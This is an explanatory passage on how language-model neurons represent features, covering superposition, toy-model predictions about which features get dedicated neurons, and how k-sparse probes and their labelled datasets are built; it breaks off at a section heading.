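# Sparse probing of individual neurons as a test of where superposition occurs

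## Neurons, features and superposition

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Much of its computation takes place in *neurons*, units that each produce a single number at each point in the text. Researchers studying how such a model works often begin by asking what makes a given neuron active. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial, theoretical answer. It showed that small artificial networks tend to reserve a neuron for a property of the input that is common and useful, and to spread rare or less useful properties over shared neurons. Do language models also give common, useful properties their own neurons?

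The same small model can contain neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to many unrelated ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined seven language models of the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smallest has a neuron that is active on French text and very little else. Another of its neurons, number 111 of layer 1, is active on "factors" in "prime factors", on the phrase "International Coven" and on many other word sequences with no common theme. Across 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe", so those 20 alone would suggest that it detects only a fragment of German.

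The main experiments of this kind date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are small by today's standards. Many researchers then turned from neurons to units that a second network learns from the model's activity. Interest in neurons returned in 2026. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, for small groups of neurons that do a recognisable job. On 10.3% of new texts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction. Most texts remained unexplained, which may reflect the search method as much as the model.

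### The MLP layer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Social security" is two tokens. "Harvard" is one token after a space and two ("Har" and "vard") without one. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The vector is therefore a running sum of what the layers so far have contributed, called the *residual stream*.

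The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another. The *MLP* layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each position separately, and hold about two thirds of the parameters. If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ stands for the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and we leave attention aside, then

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{fc}}\,\gamma(h_t^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{\text{fc}}\right) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

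Here $\gamma$ rescales the vector to a standard size. In the smallest Pythia model, the residual stream has 512 numbers, and the matrix $W_{\text{fc}}$ expands them to 2,048. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each number separately. In Pythia, $\sigma$ is the GELU, a smoothed form of the ReLU function $\max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Finally, $W_{\text{proj}}$ reduces the list back to 512 numbers, which are added to the stream.

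A *neuron* is one of those 2,048 numbers, measured just after $\sigma$. Neuron $i$ has the activation

$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot \gamma(h) + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{fc}}$. The dot product measures how far the residual stream points in the direction $w_i$, and the bias $b_i$ sets how far it must point before the neuron becomes active. The activation then scales column $i$ of $W_{\text{proj}}$, which is all the neuron contributes to later layers. Six layers of 2,048 give the smallest Pythia 12,288 neurons; the largest has 524,288.

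Newer model families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen use gated neurons, in which $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$ and both $g_i$ and $u_i$ are weighted sums of the same input. A gated neuron can take large positive or large negative values, and the two signs can mark different things in the text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore treats each gated neuron as two detectors, one for each sign. Comparisons between results on Pythia and Llama need to account for this difference.

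### Why single neurons are worth examining

The 2,048 activations are coordinates of a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and any other set of axes could describe the same point. Looking at neurons one by one only makes sense if their axes are special. Axes that are special because of the architecture are called a *privileged basis*.

In theory, the residual stream has no such axes. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another. If we rotate the stream by some matrix $R$ and build the opposite rotation into every matrix that takes input from it, all the coordinates change but the model's predictions don't. The model's behaviour therefore couldn't depend on any particular coordinate.

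The nonlinearity $\sigma$ prevents this trick from working on neurons. Suppose two neurons have the values $(1, -1)$ before a ReLU, which turns them into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$; the ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The results differ, so the choice of axes matters. A feature with its own neuron also has its own nonlinearity, and can vary without disturbing any other feature.

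Trained models depart from this account in one respect, which is that some coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. They then trained versions with random rotations between the stream and the layers. The large values disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well, so the special axes seem to be a by-product that the model doesn't need. They tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each parameter separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, illustrates the reasoning with a model whose parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward.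 Plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotations, but Adam produces a different one.

There is also direct evidence that the neuron axes are the better place to look. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama-3.1-8B match verbs to their subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). Sets of neurons could be about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which comes after $W_{\text{proj}}$ and has no privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it possible for features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it, so experiments are needed to test whether they do.

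### Features and the ways neurons can represent them

Gurnee and colleagues use *feature* to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this text is French". The field has no agreed definition, and this one is loose enough that somebody has to decide whether French is one feature or whether French nouns and French verbs are two. Researchers usually assume that a model represents each feature as a direction. If the features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activations are $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are their directions.

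A *monosemantic* neuron activates for only one feature, and a *polysemantic* neuron activates for several unrelated ones. A neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons may be monosemantic, with cutlery as its feature, while one that activates for dice and for poetry is polysemantic. A *dedicated* neuron is monosemantic and also suffices on its own to detect its feature. Whether a neuron appears monosemantic can depend on how much of its activation range one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strongest activations of neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as easy to interpret as those of learned units, but that the neurons did worse once the sample included weaker activations.

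A feature has a *distributed representation* if its direction involves several neurons. A layer is in *superposition* if it represents more features than it has dimensions. Both properties differ from polysemanticity, as the small examples below show, though people often use the three terms interchangeably. Each vector lists how much a feature changes each neuron's activation.

| Arrangement | Feature directions | Polysemantic neuron? | Distributed feature? | Superposition? |
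|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron each | French (1, 0); legal (0, 1) | no | no | no |
| Duplicate detectors | French (1, 1, 0); legal (0, 0, 1) | no | yes | no |
| Rotated axes | French (1, 1); legal (1, −1) | yes | yes | no |
| More features than neurons | French (1, 0); legal (0, 1); Python (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| One neuron, two features | Python (1); romance novel (1) | yes | no | yes |

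In an example of the rotated case, both neurons have an activation of 2 when neither feature is present. The activations $(a_1, a_2)$ are $(3, 3)$ for French text, $(3, 1)$ for legal text and $(4, 2)$ for French legal text. The first neuron rises for both French and law, so it is polysemantic. But there are two neurons for the two features, and someone who knew the rotation could recover both features exactly in every combination: the French feature is $(a_1 + a_2 - 4)/2$ and the legal feature is $(a_1 - a_2)/2$.

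No rotation helps when a third feature, Python code, has to fit into the same two neurons, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. As long as just one feature is present at a time, a ReLU can still separate them:

- French is $\text{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$
- legal is $\text{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1)$
- Python is $\text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$

However, a French legal text now gives $(1, 1)$, the same pattern as Python. This is an extreme case of *interference*, the error that arises when one feature's activity looks like another's. Interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together, which is why how rare a feature is matters so much in theories of superposition.

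The last row adapts an example from Gurnee and colleagues, who imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Each feature involves a single neuron, so none is distributed, but the layer represents 200 features. Later layers can distinguish the two features of a neuron because the residual stream already contains information about the kind of text.

Superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, because the layer represents more features than it has neurons. If a layer of 2,048 neurons responds to 10,000 features, and each feature moves at least one neuron, the average neuron responds to nearly five. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$. The network uses the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2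 - (x-y)^2\right]$, so its neurons respond to the sum or the difference of the inputs. To an observer who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time, each neuron seems to mix two things, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has four neurons. Studying a single neuron can therefore establish polysemanticity, but establishing superposition requires an argument that the layer as a whole has more features than neurons.

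"Distributed" is also ambiguous. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes two ways a network might represent coloured shapes. In composition, it might have one neuron for green and another for square, and represent a green square by activating both. In superposition, it might assign every coloured shape an arbitrary pattern over all its neurons. Both spread the green square over several neurons, but individual neurons have a meaning only in composition. The two also compete for the same space, because $m$ on-off neurons can hold either $m$ features that combine freely or a number of patterns exponential in $m$ if only one may occur at a time.

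### Storing features and computing them

Superposition can serve two purposes. In the residual stream, it stores features that an earlier layer has already computed, so that the stream can carry them to a later layer in fewer dimensions than there are features. Interference between two features is then easy to calculate because it depends on the dot product of their directions.

The neurons in the MLP layer have to compute the features. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) analyse the simplest such task, detecting whether two on-off inputs are both present. One neuron can do this for one pair by computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which equals 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. If $x_1$ means "the previous token is *social*" and $x_2$ means "this token is *security*", the neuron detects the phrase *social security*. This neuron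 is monosemantic, but 100 inputs make 4,950 pairs, and each pair would need its own neuron.

The alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, so that it activates whenever at least two of them are on. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a given pair shows whether that pair is on. If few inputs are on at once, most of those neurons stay inactive unless the pair is present, and the exceptions have little effect on the average. For a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the number of neurons required grows more slowly than any power of the number of inputs. The proof applies to very large networks, so it gives little indication of how many neurons would be saved at the size of a real layer. Every neuron here is polysemantic, and Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, note that computing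 in superposition always requires such neurons.

Storage in superposition is much better understood than computation in superposition, which is what experiments on neurons in language models test. The basic toy model of Elhage, Hume and colleagues compresses a list of features and recovers it, with no nonlinearity in the compressed layer, so it has no neurons in the sense used here. They also trained some models that compute in superposition, but trained examples remain scarce. One candidate from 2025 turned out not to do it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, modified it so that it apparently does. Their network has 50 neurons and must apply a ReLU to each of 100 rarely active inputs. Trained on the usual squared error, it handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. Trained on the fourth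 power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well, with 5 to 7 neurons for each input and 10 to 12 inputs for each neuron. The same task can therefore produce dedicated or shared neurons depending on the loss, and language models train on neither of these losses.

### Probes limited to a few neurons

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a feature, such as whether a text is French, from a model's internal activations. If a probe can use every neuron in a layer, its success shows that the information is there but reveals little about how the layer arranges it. As Olah points out, such a probe could pick out "red" even in a network that only had neurons for red squares, red circles and so on. A *k-sparse probe* can use at most $k$ neurons, so its accuracy depends more on how the information is arranged. If it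 does well with $k = 1$, one neuron separates the examples and may be dedicated to the feature. If it does badly with one neuron but well with five, the feature is distributed, and superposition is one possible reason. A neuron that passes this test may still not be dedicated to the feature, because the probe only has to separate the examples in its dataset. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed for 1,500 two-word phrases and found that neurons separated texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with a mean score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in ordinary text, the selected neurons were most active on the phrase in close to 0% of cases.

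## What toy models predict about which features get their own neuron

Researchers don't know in advance what features a language model has, but in a toy model they choose the features themselves. They decide how often each feature is active and how much it matters, train a small network on the features, and inspect the weights to see which ones share a neuron. Most of the predictions that researchers later tested in language models come from toy models, although the one about early layers does not.

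### Three outcomes for a feature

In the basic model of Elhage and colleagues, an input is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The density is $p = 1 - S$, and in most of their experiments all the features of a model have the same density. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then reconstructs it:

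$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $b$ contains one bias for each feature. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In this model, a feature's importance is the penalty for each mistake on it. The total drop in loss from representing a feature also depends on its density, because the network has few chances to make mistakes on a rare feature.

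After training, the network treats each feature in one of three ways. If $W_i$ is close to zero, the network ignores the feature and always outputs roughly its average value. If $W_i$ has a length of about 1 and is perpendicular to every other feature's direction, the feature has a dedicated dimension. If $W_i$ has that length but isn't perpendicular to all the others, the feature shares dimensions with other features.

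A network with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions shows all three outcomes as density falls. When every feature is always active, the two most important have a dimension each and the network does not represent the other three. At a density of 0.2, the four most important form two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the fifth is not represented. At 0.1, the directions of all five features form a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues saw the same order in a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, where the less important features began sharing dimensions first and the most important did so only at lower densities. Without the final ReLU, the network represented only the five most important features at every density.

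*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a similar progression for a whole layer whose features are equally important. At first the layer represents only some of the features, and these don't share. Then the represented features share, but some features are still missing. Finally the layer represents all of them.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, can be worked out by hand. The first feature has importance 1, the second has importance $I$, and both have density $p$. The calculation below assumes that weights are 1, −1 or 0, that the shared arrangement has no bias, and that the network replaces an ignored feature with its average.

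If the two features share, with $W = [1, -1]$, the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. When only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. When both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values: an input of $(0.8, 0.3)$ produces $(0.5, 0)$. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages $1/6$, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected cost is

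$$\frac{p^2(1+I)}{6}$$

If the first feature has sole use of the dimension, the only error comes from the second. Its average is $p/2$, and guessing the average every time costs its variance multiplied by its importance:

$$I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right)$$

For $I$ up to 1, the best alternative to sharing is to ignore the second feature, and sharing is better when $p < 4I/(2+5I)$. For $I$ above 1, the best alternative is to ignore the first feature, and sharing is better when $p < 4/(5+2I)$.

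A feature should get its own dimension only if $I > 2/p - 5/2$, where $I$ is its importance relative to the other feature and $p$ is the density of both. Two equally important features should therefore share a dimension whenever their density is below $4/7$, or about 0.57. A feature ten times as important as the other should get its own dimension only if $p$ exceeds 0.16. At a density of 0.01, a feature has to be nearly 200 times as important as the other.

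By the same arithmetic, if the more important feature has importance $I$ and density $q$, and its rival has density $p$, the more important one keeps the dimension when $q(1+I) > 2 - 3p/2$. For a rare rival, the right-hand side is close to 2, so a feature active half the time needs an importance of about 3, and one active a tenth of the time needs about 19. Making the rival even rarer hardly changes these values, because the damage it does and the benefit of representing it shrink together.

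Elhage and colleagues compared the same three arrangements mathematically and also trained networks over a grid of conditions, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each point and discarded the worst. Their phase diagram of the results has a region for each outcome. The boundaries between regions are abrupt because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes where two curves cross.

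The boundaries are less abrupt if the weights can take any value. Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly, apart from the biases, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He found that the best weights sometimes changed smoothly near the point where the three regions meet. He also found a fourth arrangement, for dense features that both matter, in which the two features have nearly the same direction and the network confuses them.

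### Interference from joint and separate activity

In the two-feature case, all the interference comes from moments when both features are active. Features can also interfere when only one of them is active. Suppose feature $i$ is active alone, at full strength. Its contribution to the loss is

$$I_i\left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

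The first term is the error on the feature itself, and the sum is the false activity that the feature causes in the outputs for other features. If $W_j$ and $W_i$ point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes the false activity completely. If the dot product is positive, some false activity remains unless the bias $b_j$ is negative enough to cancel it.

The two kinds of interference depend differently on density. If features are independent and each is active with probability $p$, a given pair is active together with probability $p^2$. When $p$ is small, a feature is active alone with probability close to $p$, and the benefit of representing it is also proportional to $p$. As features become rarer, the loss from joint activity therefore becomes negligible compared with the benefit, while the loss from separate activity stays proportional to the benefit.

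Features that never occur together can therefore share a dimension with little error, because joint activity adds none, however dense the features are. In the worked case above, two mutually exclusive features could share one dimension without any error, however unequal their importance. Elhage and colleagues tested whether models favor this kind of sharing, using four features and two dimensions. Pairs that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions along one line, while pairs that always occurred together ended up perpendicular.

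A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $2m$ directions with no positive dot product between any two, arranged as opposed pairs. With more features than that, some interfere even when only one is active at a time. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so a feature at full strength produces a false reading of 0.31 in each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 cancels the false readings, but with unit weights it also erases any real activity weaker than 0.31. Larger weights can partly compensate. Gurnee and colleagues later looked for large input weights combined with negative biases as a sign of superposition in language models.

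If the directions are well spread, the number of features active at once matters most. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same network with on-off features and works out when its output is positive for exactly the active features. With $d$ dimensions and $n$ features, suitable weights achieve this with high probability for random inputs with up to about $d/\log n$ active features. A guarantee for every possible combination allows only about $\sqrt{d}$. Both bounds omit constant factors, and the first depends only logarithmically on the total number of features.

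### Capacity and the importance a feature needs

In the worked case, a rare feature must be enormously important to avoid sharing, but only because there is a single dimension. With three features in two dimensions, the important feature can have one dimension to itself while the other two share the second as an opposed pair. If those two have importance 1 and the important feature has importance $I$, the loss is $p^2/3$, compared with $p^2(1+I)/6$ if the important feature is in the pair. Giving the important feature its own dimension is therefore better whenever $I$ is above 1.

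Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this kind of competition into a general account. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity is 0 if the model ignores it and 1 if it has its own dimension. Two features that point in opposite directions have a capacity of $1/2$ each, and three features spaced equally in a plane have $2/3$ each. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so training in effect divides a limited total among the features.

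When capacity is divided to minimize the loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if even its last bit of capacity reduces the loss by more than that amount, and none if even its first bit reduces it by less. Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each extra bit of capacity helps less than the one before. If returns increase, every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

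To put numbers on this, Scherlis and colleagues studied a network whose neurons square their inputs. Returns diminish there if the features have a kurtosis $k$ above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values, and for a feature that is usually zero and otherwise uniform around zero it equals $9/(5p)$. Features in this network can therefore share only at densities below 0.6, close to the 0.57 in the worked case. If one feature has importance $V$ and the other $N-1$ have importance 1, the first gets a full dimension out of $D$ when

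$$V \geq \frac{(k-1)(N-1)}{(k-3)(D-1) + 2(N-1)}$$

For two features in one dimension, the threshold reduces to $(k-1)/2$, which is about 90 at a density of 0.01 and grows like $1/p$, as in the worked case. But with more than one dimension, the threshold never exceeds $(N-1)/(D-1)$, however rare the features are. For 10,000 features in 2,048 dimensions, a feature would need to be no more than about five times as important as the rest.

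The basic model does not always behave this way. Scherlis and colleagues found that with six features in three dimensions, it kept features in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others, but with six features in five dimensions it did not. The limit of $2m$ directions may explain the difference. Three dimensions hold exactly three opposed pairs. Giving one feature its own dimension would leave two dimensions for the other five features, and two dimensions can hold only four without interference when features are active one at a time. If the network drops the fifth, the arithmetic of the worked case gives the same condition as before, $I > 2/p - 5/2$. With five dimensions, giving one feature its own dimension leaves plenty of room for the other five to pair up.

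At a density of 0.01, the importance a feature needs to get its own dimension can be a few times that of other features or a few hundred times, depending on the architecture and how crowded the layer is. The order in which features get their own dimension is the same across the models, and it is the only result that one can reasonably apply to a language model.

The basic model and the squaring network also differ in how widely a shared feature spreads. In the basic model, features often form small groups that don't interfere with one another, so with the right axes each neuron would mix only a few features. In the squaring network, all the shared features form one large group, and each involves many neurons whatever the axes. A k-sparse probe would therefore need two neurons for a shared feature in the first case and a great many in the second.

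### Versions with real neurons

In the basic model, a feature can have its own dimension without having its own neuron, because the compressed layer has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two further models with a ReLU in the middle.

The first model computes $h = \text{ReLU}(Wx)$ and then reconstructs the input from $h$ as before. It has ten features and five neurons, and each feature is 0.75 times as important as the one before. The opposed pair no longer fits into a single neuron, because an activation after a ReLU can't be negative. Features that share neurons instead correspond to combinations of neurons. Because these small networks were hard to train, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 at each density and kept the best.

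| Density | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 neurons for 3 features |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 neurons for 5 features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 neurons for 6 features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 neurons for 8 features |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | a different pair of neurons for each of the 10 features |

At densities between 0.2 and 0.5, only three neurons represent a single feature each, and those features are the three most important ones. One weakness of the model is that it doesn't need a nonlinearity in the middle to reconstruct the input. If the neurons have biases, the network learns biases large enough that the ReLU has no effect.

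The second model avoids this by computing the absolute value of each feature, which can now be negative. Each feature needs two neurons, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, so the model's 40 neurons could handle 20 features without sharing. There are 100 features, each 0.8 times as important as the one before. At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron represents one feature. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appear at 0.1. At 0.03, a small group of highly polysemantic neurons represents features of low importance, while the neurons for the most important features tend to remain monosemantic. By 0.001, every neuron is highly polysemantic.

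At intermediate densities, many neurons have a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. In a related pattern, features can share a neuron unequally. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and it contributes the correct value of 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. When B is −1, the activation is ½, and it contributes the correct 1 to B's output and only a false ¼ to A's. A second neuron suppresses B's output whenever A would disturb it, and the final ReLU removes what is left. Because A produces the first neuron's strongest activations, anyone who looked only at those would miss B.

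In these networks, density varies from one model to the next, whereas a language model contains both frequent and rare features. Elhage and colleagues came closest to testing that situation with the basic model, in which five equally important features formed a pentagon at a density of 0.05. When they made one feature more frequent, the others moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it, and the remaining four formed two opposed pairs. This supports a role for density within a single model, although the result again concerns dimensions, not neurons.

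### Where the expectation about early layers came from

None of these models has a sequence of layers, so none can predict which layers of a language model share the most. That expectation began with an earlier paper by largely the same researchers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, published in June 2022, three months before the toy models, tried to build language models with less superposition. They replaced the usual nonlinearity with

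$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest values. When each value is multiplied by its share, a pattern concentrated in one neuron, such as $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, stays almost unchanged, while a pattern spread evenly over four, $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, shrinks to a quarter of its size. This puts features spread over several neurons at a disadvantage.

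The researchers examined 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and counted it as readily interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of readily interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers later became more pessimistic about the measure because it covers only strong activations.

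Some evidence also suggested that the change had hidden some features instead of giving them their own neurons. With SoLU alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the whole activation vector to a standard size, restored their performance but also made the suppressed patterns large again. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found far more unrelated examples among the weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded. Still, performance returned when features spread across neurons could pass through again, which is circumstantial evidence that models benefit from superposition.

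In the SoLU models, the researchers noticed that many neurons in early layers join tokens into words. One is active on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Three others respond to the token "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The researchers proposed that early layers convert tokens into more meaningful units, middle layers handle more abstract properties (one neuron responds to numbers only when they count people), and late layers convert words back into tokens. They presented this as preliminary. They had made almost no progress with early neurons in ordinary models.

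In discussing the toy models, Elhage and colleagues took the further step of linking this proposal about early layers to superposition. They argued that features such as "the token *die* in Dutch" are very rare, so the neurons that detect them should be highly polysemantic. They offered this explanation after seeing the pattern in first-layer neurons, rather than predicting it in advance. Early layers are not always more polysemantic, however. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, which the same discussion attributes to high-level visual features being rarer than simple edges.

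Gurnee and colleagues expected features for word sequences, such as bigrams, to share neurons. Possible bigrams are extremely numerous, and each is rare. They are also mutually exclusive, because exactly one bigram ends at any token. Each is either present or absent, so a later layer doesn't have to recover an exact strength. The researchers expected context features to get their own neurons, because these features seem important enough to justify it and may occur together or vary in degree.

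The case for context features getting their own neurons is weaker. A passage is seldom in both French and German, so language features, like other features that rarely occur together, could share neurons with little interference. The reason to expect a separate neuron for French must be that French is frequent and important, or that it occurs together with features other than languages.

### Predictions to test

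A polysemantic neuron on its own supports none of the following predictions, since polysemanticity can also arise by chance during training.

1. **Importance:** Within a layer, features with their own neuron are more important than features that share neurons. This follows from the phase diagrams of Elhage and colleagues and from the capacity account of Scherlis and colleagues.
2. **Density:** Among equally important features, the more frequent ones are more likely to have their own neuron. The source is the pentagon experiment of Elhage and colleagues, together with the two-feature calculation.
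3. **Missing features:** The layer doesn't represent the least useful features at all, so a probe should do poorly on them however many neurons it can use. Both Elhage and colleagues and Scherlis and colleagues found this outcome.
4. **Exclusivity:** Features that never occur together share neurons more often than features that frequently do. This comes from the experiments of Elhage and colleagues with features that always or never occur together.
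5. **Main feature and tail:** Many neurons respond strongly to one feature and weakly to others, so they look monosemantic only in their strongest activations. The source is the absolute-value model of Elhage and colleagues.
6. **Early layers:** Early layers detect multi-token words and common phrases, as Elhage and colleagues proposed in the SoLU paper, and they do so with shared neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues argued. A probe with several neurons should then separate a phrase from other text better than a probe with one.
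7. **Context features:** Properties such as the language of a passage have dedicated neurons. This is the hypothesis of Gurnee and colleagues, and it depends on these features being important enough to outweigh the savings from sharing.

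## Building the labelled texts and training the probes

Researchers need texts in which they already know where a feature is present to test these predictions on a language model with k-sparse probes. Most later work of this kind builds on the study by Gurnee and colleagues, who probed for more than 100 features in the seven Pythia models. These models were trained on the same text in the same order, which makes it easier to attribute differences between them to size.

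The features fall into ten collections. Each feature is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is in French, so a collection of texts in nine languages gives nine features.

| Collection | Features | Example | Activations used | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 9 | French | average over a passage | 11% |
| Programming language | 9 | Go | average over a passage | 11% |
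| Source of the text | 9 | US patent office | average over a passage | 11% |
| Compound words | 21 | "social security" | last token | 20% |
| Part of speech | 16 | verb | one token | 20% |
| Grammatical role | 29 | subject of a passive verb | one token | 20% |
| Word form | 22 | past tense | one token | 20% |
| Spelling and spacing | 11 | all capitals | one token | 26% |
| LaTeX (scientific typesetting) | 14 | title of a paper | one token | 26% |
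| Facts about people | 17 | politician | surname | 17% to 50% |

The probe is a logistic regression. If $S$ is the set of selected neurons, with at most $k$ members, the predicted probability that the feature is present is

$$P(\text{feature}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i a_i\right)}}$$

With $k = 1$, the probe applies a threshold to one neuron. It predicts the positive class when the activation is above $-b/w_i$ if $w_i$ is positive, or below it if $w_i$ is negative. The layer's output is also a weighted sum of activations, so later layers can use the same kind of combination as the probe.

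### Choosing the negative examples

A probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, which may not be the feature the researcher intended. Suppose the feature is "politician". If every example is a person's name, labelled by whether that person is a politician, a neuron for political content in general would do well, because it would be active on the names of politicians and not on those of singers. If the negatives are random tokens instead, a neuron for people's names would do well, because few random tokens belong to a name. To rule out both alternatives, the negatives must include both the names of people who aren't politicians and political text that names no politician, and any further alternative needs its own negatives.

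Gurnee and colleagues chose negative examples separately for each collection. For verb tense, the negatives were other verbs. For LaTeX features with a natural opposite, such as numerator and denominator, half the negatives came from the opposite and half were random tokens. For facts about people, they compared people with other people and used only the surname, since a first name often reveals the person's gender. They also limited each name to three appearances, so that a neuron that responds to one famous person couldn't raise the score much.

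For the compound words, Gurnee and colleagues started from the thousand most frequent bigrams of alphabetical words in a held-out part of The Pile, the models' training text. They kept a bigram XY only if X came before fewer than 30% of the occurrences of Y, and Y came after fewer than 30% of the occurrences of X. Without this condition, one word could be nearly enough to identify the bigram. If almost every "Francisco" follows "San", for example, a neuron for "Francisco" is hard to tell apart from one for "San Francisco". From the remaining bigrams, they picked 21 by hand whose meaning differs clearly from that of the separate words, such as "prime factors" and "living room".

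For each compound word they then collected passages of 24 tokens:

- 2,000 ending in XY ("social security")
- 4,000 ending in X and a different word ("social media")
- 4,000 ending in a different word and Y ("national security")

The probe used only the activations at the last token. A neuron that responds to "security" whatever comes before it would fail on the third group, and one that responds to any word after "social" would fail on the second. But every negative example shares a word with the compound, so the "social security" dataset doesn't test whether a neuron also responds to unrelated phrases such as "prime factors". A highly polysemantic neuron can therefore score well on it, and Gurnee and colleagues found many such neurons when they looked at ordinary text.

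### Averaging over a passage

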